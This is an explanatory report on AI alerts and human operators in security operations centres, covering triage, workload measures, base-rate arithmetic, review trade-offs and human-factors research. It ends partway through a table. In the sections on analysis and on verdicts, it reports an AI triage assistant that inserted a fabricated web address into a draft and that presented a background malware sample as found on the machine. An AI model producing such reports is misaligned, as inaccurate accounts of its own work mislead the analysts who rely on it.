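# AI alerts and human operators in security operations centres: design, workload and errors

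## What security operations centres do and where AI alerts enter the work

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team, often working around the clock, that monitors for security threats and responds to them. A cyber SOC monitors an organisation's computers and networks, while a physical SOC monitors streets, stations or public buildings, mostly through cameras. An alert is a message from a detection tool warning of a possible threat. The people who handle alerts are operators, usually called analysts in a cyber SOC. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it or escalate it for investigation.

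AI now raises alerts, sorts them, investigates them and sometimes closes them without human review (auto-closing). The hope is that it will relieve operators who receive more alerts than they can examine, but it can also add work because someone has to read and check its output. Whether it reduces or increases operators' workload overall depends partly on where it is used in their routine and who makes the final decision.

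### One alert in a cyber SOC

On 6 July 2026, a network sensor at a large university recorded an internal machine connecting to a web address under trycloudflare.com. The address began with four common words joined by hyphens, which matched a detection rule. Such addresses belong to a tunnelling service that makes a machine inside a network reachable from outside, and at least one known attack group uses them to control computers it has broken into. The resulting ticket, reproduced in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), had the severity "warning" and included a request to investigate or to confirm that the traffic was legitimate.

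An analyst who takes a ticket like this works through a chain of lookups, in which each answer supplies the next query. Reputation services show whether anyone has reported the external address as malicious. The SOC's central log system shows which internal address contacted that address at the time. Another tool shows which device held the internal address then, and a device register gives the owner. The analyst then writes a report and closes the ticket or escalates it. Two doctoral students on the research team worked regular shifts in this SOC. They found that judgment took up only a small fraction of the time on a ticket, and that much of a shift went on copying values between browser tabs.

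Students run their own devices on the university's network, and it is not unusual for them to set up tunnels. That fact settles the tunnel alert, but it is in none of those databases. The researchers had built an AI assistant, the Companion, which carried out the lookups and drafted the report. On 15 tickets from this rule, the Companion's draft verdict was "uncertain" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

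Alerts follow a similar route in other cyber SOCs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes it in general terms. Detection tools on the network and on individual computers turn raw records into alerts. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the output of these tools, links related records and raises further alerts using its own rules. The alerts then wait in a queue for tier 1 analysts to triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and search for attackers that no tool has detected. Some accounts add a fourth tier, which in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) manages the centre.

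Tier 1 analysts are typically junior, and an alert that they close never reaches their more experienced colleagues. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with senior analysts at a commercial SOC to write down what tier 1 should check. Their process has 13 steps in four stages:

- whether the alert is relevant at all, given how specific and how old the rule is and whether the customer's contract covers the machine;
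- what other alerts surround it, and how often the same alert has turned out to be harmless;
- what the logs, the traffic and the behaviour of the affected machine show;
- whether there is evidence of an attack, and of its success.

The team estimated an average of ten minutes per alert.

### One alert in a video-surveillance SOC

IMPETUS's *Transformative Effects on Basic SOC Processes*, a guide from an EU project on urban security, describes camera operators who have dozens or hundreds of cameras to cover but can watch only a few screens. They seldom see an incident as it happens, so the recordings are mainly used to reconstruct it afterwards. Software that analyses every feed could help operators notice more incidents live.

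France tried such software around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, under a law of May 2023. The trial ended on 31 March 2025, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The official evaluation, available from the French public information site Vie publique, describes three layers of equipment: cameras that supply the feeds, servers that store the images and run the software, and the operators' workstations. Before an event, staff calibrated the system. They drew a detection zone in each camera's field of view and set thresholds, such as a number of people per square metre. The decree allowed eight kinds of event:

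- abandoned objects
- weapons
- movement against the normal direction of traffic
- entry into a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movement
- excessive crowd density
- fire

In the evaluation's example, the software generates a stamp that reads camera C100, 31 July 2024, 12:15, "crowd movement". The stamp can trigger an alert that directs the operator to the feed, but the software provides no other information. The systems in the trial could not mark the part of the image that set off the alert, so the operator has to find the cause and judge whether it is dangerous. If it is harmless, the operator dismisses the alert. If people are in danger, the operator calls the police, the fire service or the transport company's security staff, and keeps watching until they have the crowd under control. Guidance from the RCMP, Canada's federal police, also treats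 dispatching security staff or police as part of a complete alarm system.

The two examples require different work from the operator. A video alert contains almost no evidence, but a trained operator can often check it in seconds if the scene has not already changed. The tunnel alert came with an explanation, references and a recommendation, but still required four lookups and some local knowledge.

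### The four routines

The IMPETUS project developed AI tools for city SOCs, with field trials led by Oslo and Padua (CORDIS, *A system for increased urban security*). *Impact on Operational SOC Processes*, a page from the project's guides (IMPETUS, 2023), divides operators' work into four routines: collecting information, analysing it, activating a response, and evaluating and correcting that response. IMPETUS's *Introduction and readers guide* treats the SOC as a generic concept, so the list also fits cyber centres. Cyber centres usually divide the work into detection, analysis and response, though the *Incident Management guide* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also includes closing the incident and analysing it afterwards.

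Information collection means retrieving relevant and correct information about a situation. AI adds continuous monitoring to this work. IMPETUS had a firearm detector that checked camera feeds for guns, an anomaly detector that compared city sensor data with the normal pattern, and a tool that scanned social media for signs of trouble. Operators must verify each alert and follow more sources than before. IMPETUS's *Impact on Basic Security Operations Center (SOC) Processes* warns that mistakes at this stage can have cascading consequences, because analysis and response both react to the incoming information. The volume of information is also a hazard, and IMPETUS's *Potential Operator Overloads* cautions that the project's own tools might overwhelm operators, who may have other systems to monitor at the same time.

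During analysis, the operator narrows this material down and combines related items. Filters can shorten the search, and an assistant such as the Companion can assemble the evidence for a whole ticket. The operator then has the new task of checking that evidence. In one case that Banstola and colleagues describe, the draft listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup result. The analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the address had come from. When several tools report on the same event, someone must reconcile their reports, and IMPETUS advises SOCs to decide in advance who has the authority to do so.

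An operator may respond by phoning an officer at the scene or isolating an infected computer. IMPETUS's cyber tool suggested countermeasures, and its evacuation tool used simulations to compare ways of emptying a public space. With such tools, the operator has to assess a recommendation as well as the situation, often under time pressure. The project advises organising human monitoring before anyone acts on AI output.

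Evaluation comes last because a response can change a problem without ending it. IMPETUS points out that when police disperse a disorderly group, it may move elsewhere, and a response that nobody monitors and corrects can become insufficient or disproportionate. The anomaly detector might show where the crowd has gone. A new alert might also arrive during an evacuation and force the operator to revise a decision that others are already carrying out. Operators also have to notice when a tool has failed, and IMPETUS's *Degraded Modes* recommends including severe malfunctions in the scenarios a SOC prepares for. In cyber SOCs, analysts' verdicts can also feed back into the filters and detection rules, so wrongly closing one alert may cause the software to suppress a similar one later.

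The IMPETUS guides describe expected effects and leave the larger changes to emerge from practical use. The project tested the tools in simulated events with few operators.

### What the AI does

Tools that go by the name of AI do four different jobs, and their errors have different costs.

AI that raises alerts works on raw data, such as a video feed, network traffic or the activity of a computer. The firearm detector and the French crowd software are examples. Every mistaken alert takes up an operator's time. When the detector misses something, it raises no alert, so nobody later in the process has anything to examine.

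AI that filters or ranks works on alerts that have already been raised. Ndichu and colleagues write a filter as a function that takes measured features of an alert and returns either "pass" or "suppress". Ranking keeps all the alerts and changes their order, but if analysts never finish the queue, the alerts at the bottom are in effect lost. Related software groups alerts that seem to belong to one attack, so that the analyst opens one case instead of many. Some systems also close alerts automatically. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of AACT, which imitates analysts' past decisions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. Wrongly suppressed alerts are hard to notice because the evidence disappears from the analyst's view.

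Newer AI triage agents, usually built on a language model, investigate an alert by gathering evidence and then give a verdict. The Companion repeatedly worked out what information it still needed and called a tool to get it, until it could write a report. All its tools were read-only, so a failed run wasted an investigation but changed nothing on the university's systems. The main danger was that an analyst might believe a wrong report.

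AI that acts can block an address, disable a user's account or cut a computer off from the network. A false alarm can then interrupt legitimate work before anyone has checked the alarm. The Companion could not take these actions. Commercial products may combine several of these jobs, and a finding that "AI" reduced analysts' workload means little unless the reader knows which job the software was doing.

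### Right and wrong verdicts

A false positive is an alert, or a verdict of "malicious", where there is no threat. A false negative is a real threat that a tool or a person judges harmless or misses. Kersten and colleagues counted both kinds of error. Five junior analysts who worked without the structured process made 100 judgments on alerts for which a senior analyst had set the correct answer.

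| | Analyst escalated | Analyst closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert deserved escalation | 29 | 15 | 44 |
| Alert did not deserve it | 3 | 53 | 56 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The 3 harmless alerts that the analysts escalated are false positives, and the 15 threats they missed are false negatives. Recall, the share of real threats that the analysts caught, was 29 ÷ 44, or 66 per cent. Precision, the share of escalations that were justified, was 29 ÷ 32, or 91 per cent. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the analysts escalated, was 3 ÷ 56, or 5 per cent. Overall accuracy was a respectable 82 per cent, even though the analysts missed 15 of the 44 threats. A second group of five, who followed the process, also made 3 false escalations but missed only 5 of 44 threats, so their recall was 89 per cent.

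Not all of these percentages carry over to daily work. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of alerts that are real threats. The researchers injected attacks into the test because real ones are rare, so its base rate of 44 per cent is far above that of a working queue. A SOC also cannot calculate recall from its own tickets alone, because the denominator includes threats that everyone missed.

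The tunnel alert fits none of the cells neatly. Its rule was written to detect a certain kind of address, and it did. This is a benign trigger, an alert that correctly matches its rule but concerns activity that the organisation accepts. Rewriting the rule may not help, since the same traffic on another network could be an attack. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, who confirmed high false-positive rates, but such rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether they include benign triggers.

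An AI investigator can also turn a benign trigger into a false positive. In another ticket at the university, a Windows computer had contacted a public service that returns a machine's internet address. Malware uses such services, so the rule matched correctly. The ticket linked to a sample of that malware as background, but the Companion's draft reported the sample as though it were on the computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

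### Approving and intervening

A human in the loop is a person who must decide before an automated verdict or action takes effect. The Companion worked this way, because only an analyst could close a ticket. In a weaker arrangement, the software acts without waiting, but a person can stop or reverse the action. With auto-closing, for example, the software removes the alert from the queue, and the alert stays closed unless somebody reopens it.

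The difference matters most when operators run out of time. If approval is compulsory, unanswered alerts stay open and the backlog grows. If operators can only intervene, the software's decision stands by default, even when it is wrong. The French law contained both kinds of safeguard. It required a means of interrupting the software at any moment, which alone would not have made an operator's decision necessary. It also forbade the software to do anything beyond signalling one of the listed events, so any further action required an operator's decision.

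Requiring an analyst to approve every draft does not guarantee a real check, because the analyst can sign drafts unread and catch no errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated verdict instead of checking for oneself, so that the tool's errors become the person's errors.

### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand a task places on an operator, and the mental part of it is called cognitive load. The simplest measure of workload is time on task, such as minutes per alert. SOCs can often get this from their ticketing records, but those records do not show whether an operator spent ten minutes thinking hard or waiting for a search to finish.

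Self-ratings capture some aspects of workload that time measurements miss. The standard scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the items in all 15 possible pairs, each time choosing the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person chooses an item is its weight *w*, and with ratings *r* the overall score is Σ*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ 15. Many researchers average the ratings without weights. Ndichu and colleagues recommend the scale for studies of generative AI in SOCs, alongside investigation time and the rate of fabricated output.

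Physiological signals can measure workload continuously without interrupting the operator with questions. *Evaluation of Real-time Assessment of Human Operator Workload*, by De Groot, de Heer and colleagues, lists brain waves, sweat, pulse, pupil activity and brain oxygenation as candidates. The team chose a headband that records brain waves and pulse for SOC operators in Oslo and Padua. According to *Update on Our Ongoing Evaluation of Our Workload Monitoring System*, by De Groot, Tolhuisen and colleagues, each operator first spent two to three hours, including setup, on calibration tasks of varying difficulty. The team used these data to train a personal model that classified mental, emotional and physical load as low, medium or high. If a reading stayed high for more than three minutes, the system sent an alert to the dashboard. The evaluators had also built the system, and they still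 had to validate its models. Operators who could see their own readings reported that this added to their workload.

The three kinds of measure can disagree because they capture different things. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, one analyst closed tickets with the Companion in a median of 20.6 minutes. Before the trial, this analyst had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, and afterwards reported that the tool saved 10 minutes per ticket. The measured time and the reported saving could both be accurate, because the clock kept running through interruptions and the analyst may have given the Companion the harder tickets. The manual times were also only estimates from memory. Another analyst valued the Companion because it reduced the time spent on "boring procedural tasks" and left more for analysis, which may not shorten tickets. Pulse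 is also ambiguous, since it rises with physical movement and alarm as well as with mental effort.

A lower workload does not by itself mean fewer errors. De Groot and his co-authors assume that performance follows an inverted U, suffering when workload is either too low or too high. An operator who has stopped checking the AI's verdicts will also work faster and report less effort, so studies need to measure decisions separately from speed and effort. Such a measure can reveal alert fatigue, the decline in attention and decision quality under a long stream of mostly unimportant alerts. Ndichu and colleagues write the loss of decision quality as Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is an analyst's accuracy after time *t* on shift.

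## Why rare attacks and limited staff time produce alert overload

Almost everything that happens on a computer network is harmless, so a detector that misjudges only a tiny fraction of harmless events can still raise far more false alerts than real ones. Operators have to spend time on all of them. People who hear that a detector is "99 per cent accurate" often overlook this. They commit the base-rate fallacy by judging an alert without considering how rare attacks are.

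### Bayes' rule and rare attacks

Axelsson applied this point to computer security in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Let *I* stand for an intrusion and *A* for an alert. Recall is P(*A* given *I*), the probability of an alert when there is an intrusion. The false-positive rate is P(*A* given not *I*), the probability of an alert when there is no intrusion. An analyst looking at an alert needs to know the precision, P(*I* given *A*), which is the probability that there is an intrusion when there is an alert.

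An event is both malicious and the cause of an alert with probability P(*I*) × P(*A* given *I*). It is both harmless and the cause of an alert with probability P(not *I*) × P(*A* given not *I*). Dividing the malicious part by the total gives Bayes' rule:

P(*I* given *A*) = P(*I*) × P(*A* given *I*) ÷ [P(*I*) × P(*A* given *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(*A* given not *I*)]

Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and experiences two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. P(*I*) is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.00001), or about two-thirds. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70 per cent reduces precision only to 58 per cent. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 2 per cent, even with perfect recall. The false-positive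 rate matters so much because it applies to the benign records, which are nearly all of the total.

Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce only about 100 false alarms a day at this site. One person might manage to look at them all, but Axelsson expected that person to learn to ignore them. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations and factories. If he was right, low precision can do harm even when the workload is manageable.

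The same arithmetic makes some common performance figures misleading. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues against using overall accuracy because it mostly reflects correct verdicts on harmless traffic. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.998 per cent of Axelsson's records. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including false positives divided by all harmless events and false positives divided by all alerts. For the detector with 2 per cent precision, the first definition gives 0.1 per cent and the second gives 98 per cent.

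### From alerts to shifts

Suppose a larger centre processes 1,000,000 separate events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 a day.
- All alerts: about 1,010 a day, of which 1 per cent are real.

The false alerts here include benign triggers, which take up analysts' time in the same way. At ten minutes per alert, the average Kersten and colleagues estimated, each day's queue contains 168 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Since analysts work about five days in seven, the centre would need about 30 people, without allowing for holidays or illness. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is 2 to 10 people.

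These inputs are illustrative, and real conditions can be worse. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large centre where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, a hundredth of the share in this example. Ten minutes per alert may also be too short. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) assume 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for medium and 60 for high, based on their operational experience. They also assume that 85 per cent of alerts are low severity, 13 per cent medium and 2 per cent high, which gives an average of 13.6 minutes. At that average, the example needs nearly 29 shifts.

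Companies that sell AI for SOCs like this kind of calculation. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, estimates that handling 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but real teams do not spend ten minutes on every alert. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by the vendor Crogl, in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to handle them, and time to investigate 37 per cent. That works out at 229 investigated alerts per person per day, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Either many of these investigations were cursory, software did much of the work, or the survey averages cannot be combined in this way.

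What counts as an event matters even more. Erbacher considered a site that receives 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day and treated every network packet as a possible false positive. At an error rate of 0.37 per cent, the detector would produce about 442,700 false positives an hour. If each analyst handled 12 an hour, the site would need nearly 37,000 analysts per shift. No centre works like this, because practical tools combine packets into connections and suppress repeats. Erbacher contrasts the result with a survey in which large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. A detector whose error rate seems low in the laboratory may therefore be unusable on raw traffic, but the calculation does not estimate how many staff a SOC needs.

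### Adding a filter and another detector

Now suppose the centre installs an AI filter that removes 90 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the real ones. About 100 false and 9.4 real alerts remain. The work falls from 21 shifts a day to 2.3, which is less than the three the centre needs anyway to keep one analyst on duty around the clock.

The filter removes about one real alert every two days. The detector itself misses only one attack in ten days, so the filter now causes most of the missed attacks. An analyst who looks only at the queue will see precision rise to almost 9 per cent but won't see the attacks that the filter removed.

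The centre might use the time saved to add a second AI detector. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) gives the standard formula for detectors with independent errors. If their false-positive rates are *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, the probability that at least one raises an alert on a harmless event is 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>). If both rates are 0.1 per cent, this is just under 0.2 per cent, so false alerts almost double. The table assumes that the new detector is as good as the old one and that an event detected by both produces one alert.

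| Set-up | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision | Shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.0% | 21.0 |
| One detector and filter | 100 | 9.4 | 8.6% | 2.3 |
| Two detectors | 1,999 | 10.0 | 0.5% | 41.9 |
| Two detectors and filter | 200 | 9.5 | 4.5% | 4.4 |

Without the filter, the extra detector finds one more attack about every ten days, and each one takes about 210 additional shifts. With the filter, each additional attack that reaches an analyst takes about 22 shifts. The extra detector gains little for this work because the original already catches 99 per cent of attacks. If each had a recall of 70 per cent, the extra one would find 2.1 more attacks a day, at about ten shifts each. Real detectors also tend to miss some of the same attacks, which reduces the benefit, and to react to some of the same harmless events, which reduces the extra work.

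### The workload balance

Whether AI saves operators time depends on three quantities:

change in workload = minutes on added alerts + minutes checking AI verdicts − minutes saved on removed alerts

The change is negative, meaning the team has less work, when the minutes saved on removed alerts exceed the other two terms combined. In the example, the filter removes about 900 alerts a day and saves 9,000 minutes if nobody checks them. If an analyst spent two minutes on each removed alert, the checking would take 1,800 minutes and the net saving would still be 15 shifts. If the team instead spent the full ten minutes on a random tenth of them, the checking would take less than two shifts but would find a wrongly removed attack only about once in 20 days.

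AI triage agents save time differently when an analyst must approve every verdict. No alert leaves the queue unread, so the saving has to come from faster work on each one. Casoria and colleagues model this with four quantities. An alert takes τ minutes by hand, and the AI's answer is correct with probability *E*. Prompting the AI and checking a correct answer takes a fraction η of the manual time. A wrong answer wastes a fraction β, after which the analyst does the whole task again. The expected time per alert is

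τ × [*E*η + (1 − *E*)(1 + β)]

In their main case, η and β are both 0.75, because the analyst recognises a wrong answer only at the end of the assisted attempt. The expression in brackets then equals 1.75 − *E*, so the AI saves time only if its accuracy is above 75 per cent. An alert that takes ten minutes without the AI takes an average of 8.3 minutes with a model that is 92 per cent accurate, and 11.7 minutes with one that is 58 per cent accurate. If analysts could recognise every wrong answer immediately, β would be zero and even the less accurate model would save a little time.

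Those two accuracies are the highest and lowest that Casoria and colleagues assign to cloud-based models. They come from tests made up mainly of multiple-choice questions, and answering those is a different task from investigating an alert. Many of the tests were also run on models that are now obsolete. The break-even rule is more useful than these percentages because a SOC can apply it to its own measurements.

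The formula also shows why managers may want analysts to stop checking the tool's answers. When an answer is correct, analysts spend most of their time using the tool and verifying its output, so savings grow quickly as η approaches zero. However, Casoria and colleagues' basic model assumes that analysts detect and redo every wrong answer, which they cannot do if they stop checking. The team therefore calculated how many undetected errors full automation could make before it became unprofitable. With the most accurate cloud model and a cost of $10.22 million per breach, more than one additional breach in about seven years would eliminate the modelled profit.

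A centre can also save time by grouping alerts. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024) automatically removed some benign alerts, clustered similar alerts, and assigned each cluster to analysts with matching skills. In experiments on data from a real SOC, this reduced the backlog for an eight-hour shift by 60 per cent compared with the existing method. A smaller backlog does not show whether more attacks were missed, so errors still need to be counted separately.

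### When savings do not clear the queue

An assistant that reduces a team's total workload may still leave the team overloaded. Suppose the centre with one detector and no filter has three analysts on duty at all times, which makes nine eight-hour shifts, or 4,320 minutes, a day. Its 1,010 daily alerts take about 10,100 minutes at 10 minutes each. An assistant that cuts the time per alert to 8.3 minutes saves about 1,700 minutes a day, but the queue still grows because the remaining work takes about 8,400 minutes.

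Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the share of tasks that must go through the AI before such a queue becomes stable:

*x* > (λτ<sub>*H*</sub> − *C*) ÷ [λ(τ<sub>*H*</sub> − τ<sub>*A*</sub>)]

Here λ is the number of arriving tasks, *C* is the available staff time, and τ<sub>*H*</sub> is the time per task by hand. τ<sub>*A*</sub> is the human time per task with AI, including review and the later repair of errors that reviewers missed. If τ<sub>*A*</sub> were three minutes, the centre would have to send at least 82 per cent of its alerts through the AI. If τ<sub>*A*</sub> were more than about 4.3 minutes, even sending every alert through the AI would not be enough. The formula does not include the time the AI takes to write its draft.

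Even in a stable queue, a lower average handling time can mean longer waits. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take about an hour each with AI-assisted tasks that take half an hour to review but have a 15 per cent chance of returning as long repairs. AI-assisted tasks average 51 minutes. When one task arrives every two hours, however, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because occasional long repairs delay the tasks behind them. In their model, AI shortens the wait only when the manual team would be busy more than about 76 per cent of the time. A SOC should therefore record the spread of handling times and the cases that come back, as well as the average. The model treats the team as a single server and uses no SOC data, so other teams cannot adopt 76 per cent as a threshold.

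### Three measures of alert fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue through three quantities that a SOC can compare with limits of its own choosing.

- **Uninvestigated rate:** the number of alerts on which nobody has made a decision, divided by all alerts.
- **False-positive rate:** here the analysts' own rate, whereas the 0.1 per cent in the worked example is the detector's.
- **Loss of accuracy over a shift:** the quantity Δ*Q*(*t*) from the previous section.

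By their definition, fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds the site's limit, and severe fatigue often involves all three. The team with nine shifts can handle 432 of its 1,010 alerts, so its uninvestigated rate is 57 per cent. With the filter, the same team could examine every remaining alert.

Because few alerts are real attacks, an analyst can score well under these definitions while missing every attack. An analyst who closed every alert unread would have an uninvestigated rate of zero, because closing an alert counts as a decision, and a false-positive rate of zero. If 1 per cent of alerts were real, the analyst would also be 99 per cent accurate. These three measures therefore have to be reported with recall, the share of real attacks the analyst identifies, measured on alerts with known answers.

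### Does reviewing every alert help?

Aljumaily and colleagues modelled what happens as people review a growing share of AI alerts. Three detectors together flag 98.4 per cent of attacks and 14.3 per cent of harmless events. A human reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks among the alerts and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The system acts automatically on any alert that nobody reviews. If *p* is the share of alerts that people review, then

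- detection = 0.984 × [0.90*p* + (1 − *p*)]
- false alarms acted on = 0.143 × [0.05*p* + (1 − *p*)]

| Share reviewed | Detection | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

When people review every alert, they eliminate nearly all false alarms but also dismiss a tenth of the real attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that detection is best when people review some alerts but not all.

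The reviewers' 90 per cent recall is an assumption. A perfect reviewer would leave detection at 0.984. The junior analysts in Kersten and colleagues' study had a recall of 66 per cent without the structured process and 89 per cent with it, which would give detection of 0.65 and 0.88 under full review. The loss therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' recall, but any recall below 100 per cent causes some loss.

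The direction of the result comes from another assumption, that the system responds successfully to every alert nobody reviews. Many SOCs instead leave these alerts in a queue, where they may expire. Detection would then be 0.984 × 0.90*p*, rising from 0.11 with 12 per cent review to 0.885 with full review, so the advice would reverse. More generally, additional review improves detection whenever the reviewer's recall is higher than *u*, the probability that an unreviewed attack meets an effective response. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable automatic responses would favour more human review.

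Both equations are straight lines in *p*, so any fixed weighting of missed attacks against false alarms favours full review or none over any amount in between, except where the two exactly balance. The model also selects alerts for review at random and keeps the reviewer's accuracy constant. Ranking could instead send people the alerts on which they help most. Accuracy may fall under pressure, since Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to check only the riskiest drafts and to spend less time even on those. None of the figures come from a working SOC.

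The base rate also affects this trade-off. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that 2 per cent of events are attacks. Moving from full review to 12 per cent then stops about 1.7 more attacks per 1,000 events but causes 117 more actions against harmless activity. If only 10 of 1,000,000 daily events were malicious, the same percentages would stop less than one more attack a day and cause about 119,000 more mistaken actions, such as blocking accounts or disconnecting computers, which is more than any organisation could accept.

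### Floods of decoy alerts

An attacker can also trigger false alerts deliberately, so that operators are busy when the real attack arrives. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) call this an informational denial-of-service attack and model its effect on a control room. In their example, a stream of failed logins distracts the staff of a nuclear power plant from a gradual change in a reactor's temperature.

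In the model, an operator inspects one alert at a time while others keep arriving. Each new arrival can tempt the operator to abandon the current inspection. Arrivals also raise stress, and once their number passes a threshold, the operator works less efficiently. This threshold is higher for experienced operators and lower for complicated alerts. Ten minutes at half efficiency count as five minutes of effective inspection. If the alert needs ten effective minutes, the operator cannot reach a reliable decision in that time and has to leave it for later. A flood of alerts therefore leaves some unopened and others only partly inspected.

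This loss adds to the ordinary staffing problem. The centre with one detector, a filter and one analyst always on duty can handle 144 alerts a day and receives 109. If a hundred decoys also passed the filter in a day, the total of 209 would exceed the centre's capacity even if the analyst never slowed down.

Huang and Zhu's defence makes some new alerts less noticeable, for instance by removing the sound or using a paler colour, while the operator finishes the current inspection. The software learns from the operator's results how many alerts to mute after each type of alert. Muting protects concentration, but it may also make the operator less likely to switch to a real attack. In simulations, the best strategy reduced the modelled risk by up to 20 per cent compared with muting nothing. Huang and Zhu took the link between stress and efficiency from general psychology and did not test the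 system on operators. The benefit also depends on how well alert labels separate decoys from serious attacks, because the software uses only those labels to select which alerts to mute.

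## Laboratory experiments on false positives and operator accuracy

The calculations in the previous section mostly assume that an operator takes ten minutes over each alert and recognises a fixed share of real attacks. But a long run of false alarms could make operators slow or careless, and a tool that is nearly always right could lead them to stop checking it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, predicted both effects long before SOCs used AI. Experimenters have since tested some of these predictions on security tasks.

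### Predictions from human-factors research

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator must then watch a machine that seldom fails, which people do badly, and take over in the hardest cases with skills that have faded from lack of use. In a SOC where AI closes the routine alerts, junior analysts would see mostly difficult ones, without having practised on the easy ones.

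Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over work at four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. At each stage it can do more or less of the work. When selecting an action, for instance, it may list options for the operator, or choose one and proceed unless the operator objects. An intrusion detection system, which raises alerts about suspicious network activity, acquires and analyses information, as does an AI triage agent that only assembles evidence. An agent that recommends closing an alert also selects an action, and one that closes alerts automatically carries the action out as well.

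According to MITRE's *The Watching*, radar operators in the Second World War became much less likely to detect a signal the longer they had been on watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory by having observers watch a pointer that moved in small steps around a blank clock face and occasionally jumped two steps at once. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) reports that detection of the double jumps fell by 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It usually begins within 15 minutes, but can begin within eight in very demanding tasks.

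Rare targets may reduce operators' accuracy even when the watch is short. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. This would matter a great deal in a SOC, where real attacks may make up 1 per cent of alerts or less.

False alarms can also make people distrust alarms. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, summarise experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. People obeyed the alarm about as often as they were told it was right. They also responded more slowly to unreliable alarms, because they took time to check them. When they could not check, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore every alarm, which saved effort. A camera operator who can look at the scene should be less likely to do this than someone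 who receives only a warning.

Automation bias is the opposite danger. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described two kinds of error in the 1990s. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a problem because the automation did not report it, as when an analyst never looks at an infected computer because no tool flagged it. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, as when an analyst dismisses an alert about a real attack because the AI called it benign.

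These predictions imply a trade-off for designers of AI tools. Removing false alarms should reduce distrust, but people have less reason to check a tool that is seldom wrong, which leaves more room for automation bias.

### Degree of automation

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant the machine did more at one stage or worked at later stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. τ is +1 when every increase in automation goes with an increase in the other measure, and −1 when every increase goes with a decrease.

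| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

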